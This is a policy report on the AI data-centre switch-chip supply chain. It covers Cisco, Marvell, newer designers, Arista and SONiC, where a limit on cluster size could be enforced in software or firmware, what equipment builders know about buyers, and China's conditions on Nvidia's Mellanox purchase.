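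Cisco designed these checks to stop counterfeits and hackers, but a government could use them for other purposes. The certificates would be a reliable basis for a register, because an inspector could use them to verify a switch's identity instead of reading a label. NX-OS also requires a signed "consent token" from any engineer who wants unrestricted access to the switch's underlying Linux system. The token requires the customer's consent and works only for a limited time. Cisco could control the size of a network in a similar way, by keeping some ports off until it signed a permission for that particular switch.

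The white paper covers switches that run NX-OS, but many of the largest operators prefer SONiC. Cisco now lets customers load their own versions of SONiC on its Nexus 9000 switches as well as its 8000 series. If customers can install an operating system they have modified, the switch can't rely on Cisco's signature to authorise that system. A limit would then have to be built into the switch chip or its firmware.

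When a company sells bare chips, any firmware check would have to be built into the chip, because the buyer designs the rest of the switch. The G300's data sheet lists a tamper-resistant root of trust, a protected starting point for such checks, but not what it verifies. A government would need to know whether the chip can reject unsigned firmware on another company's board.

Cisco's management software could help with monitoring. Its Nexus One product links network measurements to the AI jobs running on the GPUs, which is closer to what an inspector would want than packet counts. But customers can analyse these data without sending them elsewhere, which Cisco promotes as an advantage for those with strict rules on data location. Cisco would therefore not necessarily see the data, and a government would have to get them from the operator.

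### The interception of Cisco equipment

In May 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents showing that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, installed surveillance implants and then sent it on. Photographs showed NSA employees opening a Cisco box. Schneier on Security's *Cisco Shipping Equipment to Fake Addresses to Foil NSA Interception* (2015) quotes a fuller version of one document, which describes an implant that contacted the agency several months after delivery and gave it access to the customer's network.

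Cisco said that if the US government had tapped its routers, it had done so without the company's knowledge or permission, according to TechRadar's *If the US government tapped Cisco routers*. Its chief executive, John Chambers, complained to President Obama in a letter dated May 15 that such practices were hurting American technology companies abroad, as *Cisco chief writes to Obama to decry NSA activities* (2014) reported. Cisco later began sending some shipments to decoy addresses to hide the real customers from interceptors.

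The effect on sales in China is hard to isolate. According to Common Dreams (2014), Cisco's orders from Brazil, Russia, India, China and Mexico together fell 13% in the quarter it reported in mid-May 2014, with drops of 27% in Brazil and 28% in Russia. The photographs could not have caused this fall, because the quarter ended in April, before they appeared.

Earlier disclosures about the NSA may have contributed. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, began leaking documents in June 2013. The Ron Paul Institute's *Cisco blames NSA Spying for Reduced Sales* (2013) reports that Chambers suggested to analysts that November that concern about NSA spying had reduced Cisco's sales in China. But Chambers had an interest in blaming the American government for weak results, and China was already favouring its own suppliers. The list from which China's central government bodies buy equipment had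 60 Cisco products in 2012 and none by late 2014. The Snowden leaks, the interception photographs and a dispute over American restrictions on Huawei all fell within that period, and nobody outside the Chinese government can say how much each mattered.

Cisco kept some of its business in China. Alibaba now runs routers with Cisco's 51.2 Tb/s P200 chip at scale, according to AiSeek. AiSeek's summary is a weak source on its own, but Cisco's *Build the open infrastructure powering the AI era* lists Alibaba Cloud among the companies Cisco worked with for an industry summit in October 2026.

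The NSA did not need Cisco's help to alter the equipment. Signed start-up would make such tampering harder today, at least if the implant changed the software or replaced a listed component. It also makes the signing keys more valuable, because a government that could order Cisco to sign altered firmware would not have to open any boxes. Foreign buyers would have reason to suspect similar tampering in any lock that Washington required, even if its purpose were published. An independent check of the firmware might reassure some of them, but a buyer that already distrusted American equipment would probably look for a domestic supplier first.

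### Marvell's Teralynx

Marvell, an American chip designer, got its main line of Ethernet switch chips by buying the start-up Innovium. Rajiv Khemani left the chip company Cavium in 2015 and co-founded Innovium, which developed the Teralynx chips for large cloud companies. Marvell bought it for $1.1 billion in 2021, according to The Next Platform's *Upscale AI Nabs Cash To Forge “SkyHammer” Scale Up Fabric Switch*. Fortune (2026) calls Innovium the only start-up in a decade to take meaningful market share from Broadcom in network chips.

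The 51.2 Tb/s Teralynx 10 entered volume production in 2024. The newer Teralynx T100 competes with Tomahawk 6 and the G300, but it is unclear whether customers can get it in large numbers yet. A buyer could still build a large cluster with the Teralynx 10, but would need about three times as many chips.

Marvell has tried several approaches to scale-up networks. It offered custom switches for UALink, the open rival to NVLink. In early 2026 it bought XConn, which makes switches for PCIe connections inside servers, for $540 million, saying the purchase would strengthen its UALink work. It also bought Celestial AI, which develops optical links between chips. By December 2026 it had dropped its native UALink switches in favour of Ethernet.

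### Whether Marvell is still independent of Nvidia

Nvidia and Marvell announced the $2 billion investment and their NVLink Fusion partnership on March 31, 2026. They will also work together on silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data to and from chips.

The $2 billion from Nvidia was significant for Marvell, which had ended its previous quarter with $2.64 billion in cash, according to the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Nvidia’s $2 billion investment in Marvell*. But Marvell was worth well over $50 billion at the time, so Nvidia's stake was below 4%, far too little to decide a shareholder vote.

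Nvidia's influence comes more from the technology it supplies. Marvell's NVLink Fusion products need that technology, so Nvidia could stop Marvell from selling them to a particular buyer. It could not block sales of Teralynx in this way, because Teralynx is an Ethernet chip that works without NVLink. Marvell also has strong reasons not to favour Nvidia. It designs custom chips for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia invests $2 billion in Marvell to deepen NVLink Fusion partnership* describes Marvell as one of Nvidia's biggest competitors. These customers order custom chips largely to depend less on Nvidia, and they could move their business to Broadcom if Marvell acted on Nvidia's behalf.

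Marvell retreated from UALink eight months after the investment. Weak demand explains the decision at least as well as Nvidia's influence does. The retreat is roughly what Nvidia would have asked for if it had wanted to weaken rivals to NVLink, but Marvell turned to Ethernet, which also competes with NVLink, and other companies were abandoning UALink at the same time.

Marvell still looks independent of Nvidia as a source of scale-out chips, but less so for scale-up chips. The difference matters if Nvidia alone refuses to sell to a buyer, but it matters little if the US government bans the sale, since the government can also ban Marvell from selling.

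### UALink and the shortage of switches for it

UALink lets accelerators from different companies read and write each other's memory through a shared switch. Its backers include AMD and Intel, and the board of the consortium that writes the standard has also included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Apple and China's Alibaba. Version 1.0 connects up to 1,024 accelerators. Each lane carries 200 Gb/s, and four lanes form a port of up to 800 Gb/s, according to Introl's *Marvell以5.4亿美元收购XConn*. An accelerator would need nine such ports to match the 7.2 Tb/s of each GPU in Nvidia's GB200 rack.

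UALink accelerators have arrived before UALink switches. 3DTested said the supply of switches was probably the main constraint on UALink, and warned that AMD's MI400 accelerators might have to send UALink messages over Ethernet instead. AMD did this in its Helios rack, which uses an HPE switch built on Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chip. Broadcom has so far gained another customer from a standard meant to give buyers more choice.

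A government also has less to withhold with UALink than with NVLink, because any designer, including one in China, can build a switch from the specification. To restrict UALink clusters, a government would have to restrict the switch chips or the accelerators themselves.

### The newer designers

Astera Labs, in California, has got furthest with customers. Its Scorpio X-Series switch chip has 320 lanes of PCIe 6 and is shipping to large cloud companies, according to Converge Digest. Production was due to increase in the second half of 2026, according to *Astera Labs' 320-Lane Scorpio X-Series Pushes a Memory-Semantic Scale-Up Fabric* (2026). At 64 Gb/s per lane, the chip carries about 20.5 Tb/s, a fifth of a Tomahawk 6's capacity. Giving 72 accelerators the bandwidth of a GB200 rack would take about 29 of these chips, compared with 18 NVSwitches. That is practical for one rack, but the chip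 uses PCIe, not Ethernet, so it can't replace the switches that join thousands of accelerators into a cluster.

Upscale AI, also in California, is designing a scale-up switch called SkyHammer. Its executive chairman, Khemani, co-founded Innovium. Upscale AI had raised $500 million by June 2026, but Fortune points out that designing one advanced chip costs hundreds of millions. The company aimed to release a UALink switch in the fourth quarter of 2026, so customers are unlikely to have more than early units. The move from UALink to Ethernet came at a bad time for Upscale AI, although it could adapt its design.

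Two designers outside the United States are further behind in speed. Xsight Labs, in Israel, sells the X2, a 12.8 Tb/s Ethernet chip. Panmnesia, in South Korea, has offered samples of a switch for PCIe 6 and CXL, a standard that lets processors share memory over PCIe connections. Like Astera's, the switch is meant to connect nearby devices.

| Designer | Country | Chip | Speed | Status in late 2026 |
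|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco | United States | Silicon One G300 | 102.4 Tb/s | First switches shipping |
| Marvell | United States | Teralynx 10 | 51.2 Tb/s | In volume production |
| Marvell | United States | Teralynx T100 | 100-terabit class | Announced, deliveries unclear |
| Astera Labs | United States | Scorpio X-Series | about 20.5 Tb/s | Shipping to cloud companies |
| Upscale AI | United States | SkyHammer | 200 Gb/s per lane under UALink 1.0 | First products planned for late 2026 |
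| Xsight Labs | Israel | X2 | 12.8 Tb/s | On sale |
| Panmnesia | South Korea | PCIe 6 and CXL switch | 64 Gb/s per lane | Samples |

### How soon a refused buyer could get chips

If only Broadcom refused to supply a buyer, the buyer could order complete switches from Cisco at once. Most of the delay would be spent waiting for parts. If Cisco's lead times are similar to Arista's, a new customer would get its switches in about a year. A company that designs its own switches would also need a new circuit board and new software. Judging by Meta's experience, that work would take at least a year, and perhaps two for a company with fewer engineers. Such a company could shorten the delay by designing two versions of its switch in advance, as Meta did.

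A buyer that Nvidia refused could also turn to Cisco for its scale-out switches, but none of these companies sells a replacement for NVSwitch.

If the US government stopped all the American companies from selling, the choice outside China would shrink to chips like the X2. Connecting 131,072 accelerators at 800 Gb/s each would take about 41,000 X2s, 13 times as many chips as with the G300 or Tomahawk 6. The cost, power and number of cables would make a network this large unattractive, although a smaller cluster would be manageable. The US government might be able to block even these chips, since foreign designers use American design software and foundries use American manufacturing equipment.

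A foreign company could try to develop a faster chip. Innovium, which had experienced founders and access to American engineers and customers, took about six years from its founding to its $1.1 billion sale to Marvell. Xsight already has a working product, but it would still have to increase the product's capacity eightfold and secure production at TSMC. Even with generous state support, a comparable chip from Israel or South Korea would probably take several years.

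## Arista, contract manufacturers and the open operating system SONiC

Most of Broadcom's switch chips reach data centres inside switches from Arista or from contract manufacturers such as Celestica. The chip can be the same in both cases, but a different company writes the software, which affects who could enforce or remove a limit on the switch.

### Two ways to buy a switch

Arista, based in California, designs switches around Broadcom's chips and sells them with its own operating system, EOS. EOS runs on Linux, but Arista keeps most of the code closed and writes the updates itself. Customers usually buy support with the switches and renew it every year or every few years. These contracts bring in nearly all of Arista's service revenue, which grew 27.7% to $1.4 billion in 2025, according to the Henry Fund (2026), an investment fund run by students at the University of Iowa.

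A cloud company can instead order a white-box switch from Celestica, Accton, Quanta or another manufacturer, and install SONiC or its own system. Some buyers also design the hardware. Meta, which runs its own switch software, announced in *OCP Summit 2025* (2025) that it was giving new switch designs to the Open Compute Project. White-box switches are usually cheaper. GSI's *SONiC Overview* (2026), a guide from a German physics laboratory, puts the saving at 40% to 60% for a switch with 48 ports of 100 Gb/s, including software and support. The saving may differ for the much faster switches used in AI clusters. But the buyer needs engineers who can test, update and repair the software.

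The two ways overlap. Microsoft listed Arista among the makers of SONiC-compatible hardware in 2017, and Dell and Broadcom sell supported versions of SONiC. An inspector therefore can't tell from the brand on a switch who controls its software.

### SONiC layer by layer

SONiC runs on a small ordinary computer inside the switch, next to the switch chip. It is based on Debian, a free version of Linux, which starts the computer and manages its memory. The network functions run on top of Debian in containers, separate packages of software that engineers can restart or replace one at a time. One container handles routing, for example, and another monitors the fans and temperature sensors. The containers exchange information through a shared database called Redis.

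GSI describes how a new route gets from a neighbouring switch to the chip. The routing container learns the route through BGP, a protocol switches use to tell one another which machines they can reach, and writes it to the database. A program called orchagent then translates the route into the terms of the Switch Abstraction Interface (SAI), a common set of instructions for switch chips. A container called syncd sends the instruction through SAI to the chip maker's software, which writes the route into the chip's forwarding table.

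Microsoft made SAI open source in 2015. Each chip maker supplies a library that carries out SAI's instructions on its own chips, so an operator can run the same version of SONiC on chips from Broadcom, Nvidia or Marvell. The definition of SAI is public, but Broadcom's library is closed. According to SONiC's FAQ, a library depends on the chip maker's development kit, which may also be closed. When a user asked in 2018 whether the SONiC team had written its own library for Broadcom's chips, a maintainer told the user to contact Broadcom (pawmas, 2018).

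| Layer | Who writes it | Could the owner remove a limit placed there? |
|---|---|---|
| Debian Linux | Open-source developers | Yes, by changing the code and rebuilding SONiC |
| Routing and other containers | SONiC's developers | Yes, in the same way |
| Database, orchagent and syncd | SONiC's developers | Yes, in the same way |
| SAI library and development kit | Chip maker | With some effort, by altering the compiled code or keeping an older version |
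| Firmware on the chip | Chip maker | Not in practice if the chip rejects unsigned firmware, otherwise with effort |
| Circuits of the chip | Chip maker | No |

### Where a limit would hold

If a government wanted to stop Ethernet switches from forming very large clusters, the easiest place to write a limit would be SONiC's routing container. *How SONiC Powers the World's Largest AI Infrastructure* (Lu and Mahajan, 2026) reports that each switch at Microsoft's Fairwater site exchanges routes with 512 neighbours, and that developers needed about 20 patches to the routing software to support this. A version of SONiC that accepted only 64 neighbours would rule out that design.

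The owner could find such a limit in the public code, delete it and build a new version. Nokia publishes instructions for building SONiC for its own switches. The steps are to copy the code, download the remaining parts, select Broadcom as the chip maker and start the compiler. A limit in EOS would be harder to remove, because Arista's customers can't rebuild EOS from source. But they could replace EOS with SONiC on Arista switches that support it.

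Secure Boot, which lets a switch start only software with a valid signature, could stop an owner from replacing the software if someone else holds the signing keys. But NVIDIA's *Protect Your Network with Secure Boot in SONiC* explains that owners can sign SONiC with their own keys, without any vendor's approval. Secure Boot then protects the switch from hackers without restricting what its owner can run.

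Some of Dell's switches come with Secure Boot on and run only signed operating systems, according to Dell's *Sonic OS UEFI Secure Boot*. Owners of these switches could not remove a limit built into the operating system if Dell kept the signing keys and owners could not turn Secure Boot off. Dell describes the setting as a default, which suggests that owners can turn it off. A large cloud company that specifies its own switches would also insist on holding the keys, so the limit would mainly restrict smaller buyers.

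Broadcom's closed library seems a better place for a limit because owners normally can't read it, but a skilled engineer could still find the check and alter the compiled code, since the library runs on a processor the owner controls. Broadcom would also struggle to keep the library from a particular buyer. Topping (2025), in *Building image for AS5712-54X*, found that SONiC's build process downloads the library from an online storage site. In *Need help* (2026), a discussion on the SONiC mailing list, a user called 奶油君 learned how to find the library on a switch already running.

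If Broadcom put the limit in the first library for a new chip, owners would have no older version to fall back on. But Broadcom would still need a signature check on the chip itself to stop them from using altered copies.

The Open Compute Project's *Secure Boot* design sets three requirements for such a check on server components. Each component must store the maker's public key securely, use it to verify the firmware's signature, and be able to reject old firmware that the maker has revoked. Without the third requirement, an owner could get around a new limit by loading older signed firmware that lacks it.

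With open software, therefore, any lasting limit has to be built into the chip or its signed firmware, at least for operators that choose their own software and hold their own keys, as most of the largest cloud companies do. A locked operating system might be enough for smaller buyers.

Even if a chip's firmware limited the size of its forwarding table, that would not necessarily limit the number of machines in a cluster. An InfiniBand switch needs a table entry for every address in its subnet, but an Ethernet switch that routes by internet address can use one entry for a whole group of machines. SONiC also supports source routing, in which the sending machine's network card writes the path into the packet and each switch reads only the next step.

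Signed firmware could more reliably limit the number of active ports or their speed, because the chip controls both directly. However, an operator could still compensate by using more switches.

### Who develops SONiC and who uses it

A government might hope to reach every SONiC user at once by having the limit added to the official version. Microsoft developed SONiC for its Azure cloud with the Open Compute Project, released the code in 2016 and handed the project to the Linux Foundation in 2022.

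*The SONiC Fund Charter* (Linux Foundation, 2022) lets each premier member, the top class of membership, appoint one representative to the governing board. Ordinary corporate members together elect between one and three representatives, and the technical steering committee has one seat. The board controls the budget and makes most decisions by simple majority, while the technical project has its own charter. The fund's charter lets the board exclude companies only on reasonable grounds that apply equally to everyone.

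The SONiC Foundation's premier members include Microsoft, Google, Broadcom, Nvidia, Cisco, Marvell, Arista and the Chinese company Alibaba, according to the Linux Foundation's *Nokia Joins SONiC Foundation as Premier Member*. Alibaba's vote on the board counts as much as Microsoft's. Microsoft contributes the most to the project, while Nvidia and Broadcom each claim, in *Open Network Software for Ethernet Switches*, to be the second-largest contributor.

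The US government could order the Linux Foundation and the American members to put a limit in the official version. But SONiC's licence, Apache 2.0, lets anyone keep, change and share the code, so users in other countries could keep using a version without the limit. They would lose some of the shared work after such a split, particularly on new chips, but their existing system would keep running.

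ONUG's *State of Enterprise SONiC® Adoption* counts more than 4,300 contributors to the project from over 520 organisations in 2026. The Linux Foundation's *SONiC, the Leading Open Source Network Operating System, Sees Unparalleled Growth* (2024) put the count at 4,250 contributors from the same number of organisations in April 2024. Either growth has nearly stopped or nobody has updated the count properly. GSI's figure of 858 people active in a quarter is probably a better guide to how many work on SONiC now.

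Microsoft runs SONiC on more than 90% of its first-layer switches, which connect directly to servers, and on more than 80% of its second-layer switches (Lu, *SRv6 uSID for Hyperscalers*, April 2025).

Microsoft designed Fairwater's network for up to 512,000 GPUs. Each switch has a capacity of about 51 Tb/s, divided into 512 ports of 100 Gb/s. Every GPU's network card connects to eight parallel networks, for a total of 800 Gb/s. At three switch ports per connection, 512,000 GPUs would need about 24,000 switches. One set of eight such networks can connect only 131,072 GPUs, so Microsoft presumably plans about four sets.

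Microsoft's design makes a ban on the newest chips less effective. With eight parallel networks, a developer can connect 131,072 accelerators through 6,144 of the older 51.2 Tb/s chips. That is only twice the number of newest-generation chips it would need, compared with more than three times as many with four parallel networks. The eight-way design requires more cables, and its routing software must handle 512 neighbours, but SONiC has publicly offered such software since late 2025.

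Chinese cloud companies also rely on SONiC. Alibaba runs SONiC-based software on more than 100,000 white-box devices, in 28 regions according to ONUG. The SONiC Foundation's *SONiC Alibaba Data Center Network Use Case* (2024) gave the same total in January 2024, so the current number is probably higher. Baidu has adapted SONiC for Tianchi, its system for training large models, according to the SONiC Foundation's *SONiC China Forum 2026* (2026). Tencent spoke at the same forum, and ByteDance took part in a SONiC meeting in Beijing in 2025, but taking part in these events doesn't show how much either company uses SONiC.

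These companies already have the code and the engineers to maintain it. Withholding future versions of SONiC would therefore do much less to limit their clusters than withholding the chips it runs on.

### What equipment builders know about buyers

Builders know who bought each switch, but Broadcom often does not. Two customers provided 26% and 16% of Arista's revenue in 2025, according to Medici List. Arista (2026) reported revenue of about $9 billion that year, so these two customers spent roughly $2.3 billion and $1.4 billion. They are probably Microsoft and Meta, which the Henry Fund names as major buyers for AI clusters.

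Builders also usually know where their switches go. Arista sends finished switches through four sites in the United States, the Netherlands and Singapore, where workers do the final configuration and ship the orders. Records from these sites could link serial numbers to delivery addresses. The shortage also forces customers to order far ahead, so a builder may learn of a planned cluster many months before it opens.

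A support contract can keep this knowledge up to date after delivery. To send a replacement part or an engineer, the company needs to know which switch has failed and where it is. A renewed contract also suggests that the switches are still in use. Arista sells monitoring software called CloudVision, which can relate network measurements to individual AI jobs. If Arista hosts the software for a customer, the measurements go to servers that Arista controls. The largest cloud companies usually do their own monitoring.

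White-box buyers often do without this support. When Broadcom's IT department moved its network to SONiC, it stopped paying millions of dollars a year for support contracts, according to the SONiC Foundation's *How Broadcom Unified 10,000+ Switches Across 7 Data Centers and 93 Sites* (2026). The manufacturer may still handle repairs under warranty, but it has no regular reason to ask how the customer uses the switches.

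### How well builders could report large orders

Builders already track AI orders for commercial reasons. Cisco, for example, reported $9.3 billion of AI orders from the largest cloud companies in its fiscal 2026 results, according to Lightwave. If a government required reports on large orders, much of the information would come from records builders already keep.

A report of a switch order would have to include the model and speed of the switches, because the number alone could mislead. Broadcom's data centre in Las Vegas, which serves the company's ordinary computing, has nearly 5,000 switches in 1,400 racks. A cluster of 131,072 accelerators needs only 3,072 of the newest switches. The top-layer switches in Las Vegas use Trident 4 chips, which are much slower than those in new AI clusters, so an official who saw the models could disregard the order.

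Split orders would be harder to detect. If a buyer divided the 375 switches for a cluster of 16,000 accelerators among four builders, each would receive an order for fewer than 100. Even a government that combined the builders' reports could miss the cluster if the buyer ordered through subsidiaries or resellers. Arista sells partly through resellers, so even an accurate report from Arista might list a reseller instead of the final buyer.

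The chip maker sometimes knows a switch's buyer at least as well as the company that builds the switch does. A company that designs its own switch needs technical help from the chip maker, as Meta did for the Wedge400C. The factory that assembles the switch may learn less about its purpose. Jiang's *eCore Network Architecture and Whitebox Evolution of Alibaba's Service-Oriented DCI Network* describes a router with 64 ports of 800 Gb/s that Alibaba developed in-house around Cisco's P200 chip. Broadcom also knows a great deal about the six companies for which it designs accelerators.

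Builders are still better placed than chip makers to report most large orders, because they know the delivery address and which switches went there together. The exceptions are mostly orders from very large companies, whose clusters a government can find in other ways. For other orders, the builder's records are probably the first in the supply chain to connect a particular switch to its user.

Collecting those records would involve more governments than collecting Broadcom's. Arista is American, but its main manufacturing partners, Jabil, Sanmina and Foxconn, make its switches in Malaysia, Vietnam and Mexico. Celestica has its headquarters in Toronto and large plants in Thailand and Malaysia. Accton and Quanta are Taiwanese, and Accton also has a factory in Vietnam. Inspur is Chinese, and the IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog lists it among the suppliers of white-box switches to large cloud companies.

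The location of the company that keeps the sales records matters more than the location of the factory. The United States could require reports from Arista directly, and could probably get them from Celestica and the Taiwanese builders by making them a condition of buying American chips. Inspur would be harder to rely on, because the Chinese government could forbid it from sharing customer details, and American officials would have little chance to check its records.

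## China's conditions on the Mellanox purchase and its antitrust case against Nvidia

The US government can regulate most designers of AI switch chips because they are American, but China has also placed obligations on these companies through its merger reviews. In 2020, China's State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) attached seven conditions to Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, which gave Nvidia its InfiniBand and Ethernet switches. SAMR has since preliminarily found that Nvidia broke its commitments. Nvidia says the finding concerns steps it took to obey American export law.

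### A purchase that needed Beijing's approval

Nvidia announced on March 11, 2019 that it would buy Mellanox for $125 per share, or $6.9 billion in total, according to AIwire's *NVIDIA Receives Approval to Proceed with Mellanox Acquisition from China’s Antitrust Authority* (2020). Mellanox had revenue of $1.33 billion in 2019. Caixin's *Beijing Puts Strings on Approval for Nvidia’s $6.9 Billion Deal* (2020) reported that Mellanox's customers included Amazon, Microsoft and Google, as well as Alibaba and Tencent.

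Nvidia and Mellanox were both foreign companies that sold a lot in China. Foreign companies must file their mergers with the Chinese authorities if their sales in China and worldwide exceed certain thresholds, as Wei Shilin, a Beijing competition lawyer, explained to Ni (2024) in *涉嫌违反中国反垄断法,英伟达被立案调查*. The United States and the European Union have similar rules.

Nvidia filed the deal with SAMR in late April 2019. SAMR formally accepted the filing only on August 15, which started a 180-day legal limit on the review. On February 9, 2020, with two days left, the companies withdrew the filing. SAMR accepted a new one three days later, which restarted the 180 days. Companies often withdraw and refile in Chinese reviews of chip mergers when they have not yet agreed on conditions with the regulator.

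The American, Mexican and European authorities cleared the purchase before China's antitrust regulator, SAMR, did, and the European Commission set no conditions. Nvidia and Mellanox had extended their own deadline for completing the purchase to June 10, 2020. They submitted their final promises to SAMR on April 10, and SAMR approved the purchase on April 16, according to *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by the American law firm Akin Gump.

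A regulator that can delay a merger has bargaining power even if it never prohibits one. Qualcomm, an American chip designer, gave up its purchase of the Dutch company NXP in 2018 after waiting about 18 months for Chinese approval. The law firm Akin Gump thinks Nvidia got approval sooner partly because it made strong promises early, and partly because China wanted to look like a responsible participant in the world economy.

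### Why SAMR objected

SAMR examined three products. Its figures show how dominant each company was in China:

| Product | Seller | Share worldwide | Share in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU accelerators | Nvidia | 90–95% | 95–100% |
| Dedicated network equipment, such as InfiniBand | Mellanox | 55–60% | 80–85% |
| High-speed Ethernet network cards | Mellanox | 60–65% | 65–70% |

The two companies hardly competed, so the purchase would not remove a rival from any of these markets. SAMR worried instead about products that the same customers buy together. A customer that needs Nvidia's GPUs has almost no other supplier, so Nvidia could require it to buy Mellanox's network equipment as well, and refuse to sell to it if it objected.

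Nvidia could get a similar result by technical means. If its GPUs worked badly with other companies' network equipment, or Mellanox's equipment worked badly with other companies' accelerators, customers would have to buy both from Nvidia. SAMR also noted that makers of rival accelerators and network equipment have to share confidential details so that their products work with Nvidia's and Mellanox's. After the merger, Nvidia could use those details to compete with them, according to the Chinese law firm AnJie's summary of the decision, published by Conventus Law (2020).

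### The seven conditions

SAMR published five conditions and kept two confidential. All five are behavioural conditions, promises about future conduct, and they left Nvidia free to own all of Mellanox:

- Nvidia may not force customers in China to buy its GPUs and Mellanox's network equipment together. Nor may it stop them from buying or using either product separately, or give those who do so worse service, prices or software.
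- Nvidia must keep supplying both products, with their software and accessories, to China on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms.
- Nvidia's GPUs must keep working with other companies' network equipment, and Mellanox's network equipment must keep working with other companies' accelerators.
- Nvidia must maintain Mellanox's open-source commitment for the software that sends data between two machines or among many at once.
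- Nvidia must protect the confidential information of other makers of accelerators and network equipment.

Under the supply condition, customers, distributors and equipment makers must have the opportunity to buy and stockpile products for up to a year. SAMR had never imposed such a term before. Akin Gump believes this term and the condition on open-source software were both meant partly to protect Chinese buyers if the United States tightened its export rules.

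Caixin reported at the time that Chinese customers worried Mellanox's equipment could end up on US lists of restricted products once an American company owned Mellanox. Stockpiling would soften the effect of such a restriction. For example, a two-layer InfiniBand network for 10,368 accelerators needs 216 of Nvidia's Q3400 switches, so a company with that many in storage could still build one more such cluster after a ban.

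To protect rivals' information, Nvidia must sign confidentiality agreements, store the information separately and train its staff. According to Akin Gump, it must also keep its GPU and network teams completely apart and stop them from exchanging confidential information. If SAMR applied this requirement literally, Nvidia could hardly design a rack in which GPUs and switches work as one machine. Yet Nvidia has openly designed such racks, and it adapted the management software for newer NVSwitches from its InfiniBand software. In practice, the separation probably covers only the people who handle rivals' information.

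SAMR also blacked out two of the conditions in its published decision. Akin Gump had never seen SAMR or its predecessor redact any part of a published decision before. The firm assumed that the reason was national security, because some of Mellanox's supercomputing customers probably had military connections. It also mentioned an unconfirmed rumour that the parties had discussed keeping the two companies' research and development separate.

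The conditions do not expire automatically. Nvidia could apply for their removal after six years, from April 2026, but even if it has met every condition, it remains bound until SAMR agrees to lift them. SAMR has little reason to do so while an investigation is open. By contrast, the conditions SAMR had placed on another chip merger eight days earlier, Infineon's purchase of Cypress, were due to expire automatically after five years.

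### The investigation and the preliminary finding

SAMR announced on December 9, 2024, that it was investigating Nvidia for suspected violations of the Anti-Monopoly Law and of the 2020 decision. A week earlier, the Biden administration had tightened its controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

The announcement did not identify the condition that Nvidia had allegedly broken. Wei told Ni that an outside trustee appointed to monitor the conditions, or SAMR itself, could have found a problem. He also said that behavioural conditions are hard to supervise at a high-technology company, which leaves the company considerable room in how it carries them out. An official would need to know a lot about network software, for example, to tell whether a rival's switch is slow because of its own design or because of something Nvidia changed.

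On September 15, 2025, SAMR announced its preliminary finding that Nvidia had violated the law and the 2020 decision, as Xinhua's *China launches further probe into Nvidia's anti-trust violations* (2025) reported. SAMR again gave no details. It said it would investigate further before deciding on penalties, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe* (2025).

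Nvidia has since said in regulatory filings that the finding stems from the weaker products it had sold in China to comply with American export law, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Nvidia agreed not to move key tech to US*. By Nvidia's account, SAMR regards selling these weaker products as unfair discrimination against Chinese customers.

The explanation is plausible, because the supply condition requires non-discriminatory terms and Nvidia did sell China different products. The H800 had slower links to other accelerators, which reduced its performance in clusters. The law firms' summaries of the 2020 conditions mention no exception for products that another country forbids Nvidia to sell. But Nvidia has an interest in presenting itself as caught between two governments, and SAMR may also have found ordinary violations, such as forcing customers to buy GPUs and network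 equipment together. Only a decision in which SAMR explains its reasoning would settle this.

### What a penalty could cost

China raised its fines shortly before the American controls created this conflict. Until August 2022, the maximum fine for an unlawful merger was 500,000 yuan, or about $70,000. The amended law allows up to 10% of the previous year's sales if the merger harms or may harm competition. SAMR can also order a company to sell shares or assets, or otherwise undo the merger. If SAMR treated Nvidia's conduct as abuse of a dominant position, the fine would be between 1% and 10% of sales, and SAMR could also confiscate unlawful gains. In especially serious cases, it can multiply a fine by two to five.

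The size of the fine depends heavily on which sales SAMR counts. When China fined Qualcomm $975 million in 2015 for abusing its dominance, the fine was 8% of the company's sales in China. Nvidia's sales to customers with headquarters in China were $4.6 billion in the quarter to April 2026. A year of sales at that level would total about $18 billion, and the usual maximum fine would be about $1.8 billion, roughly 3% of Nvidia's $58.3 billion net income in the April quarter.

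If SAMR counted worldwide sales, the maximum fine would be far higher. Nvidia's revenue was about $216 billion in the fiscal year to January 2026, so 10% would be about $21.6 billion, more than a third of that quarter's profit. Such a fine would break with the Qualcomm precedent and probably provoke the American government.

An order to undo the purchase looks even less likely. Nvidia has spent more than six years building Mellanox's technology into its products. SAMR has no direct power over factories or offices in Israel, so it could only threaten Nvidia's business in China. Still, SAMR does use such orders. In 2025, it prohibited two mergers and ordered the parties to a third to restore the situation that existed before the deal closed, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's review of the year, *蛇年回顾* (2026).

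SAMR had not announced a final finding by December 3, 2026, more than 14 months after the preliminary one.

### The agreement disclosed in December 2026

On December 2, 2026, members of two US House committees interviewed Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs one of the committees, then said Teter had revealed a secret promise to China's Communist Party that Nvidia would not move "critical technology" to the United States. Moolenaar said Nvidia had made the promise as a condition of the Mellanox purchase (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026).

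Moolenaar did not say which technology the agreement covered, where that technology had to stay, or whether the agreement still applied. The Jerusalem Post reported that Nvidia declined to comment and that Reuters could not determine whether the agreement was one of the two confidential conditions.

The next day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified at a Senate hearing on export controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). When Senator Jim Banks read him Moolenaar's statement, Huang replied, "It wasn't a secret, it's a non-public agreement" (Shalev, 2026, *Huang Promised Beijing To Keep Israeli Tech Out of America*). Huang said Nvidia had wanted to keep Mellanox's engineers in Israel, where the company had 2,500 people at the time of the purchase and now has about 7,000.

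Huang acknowledged an agreement under oath, so it is fairly clear that one exists, but much less clear what it contains. Moolenaar is a critic of Nvidia who wants Congress to pass new export legislation, and he chose which part of Teter's interview to describe. "Critical technology" could mean research, patents, manufacturing or the people who do the work.

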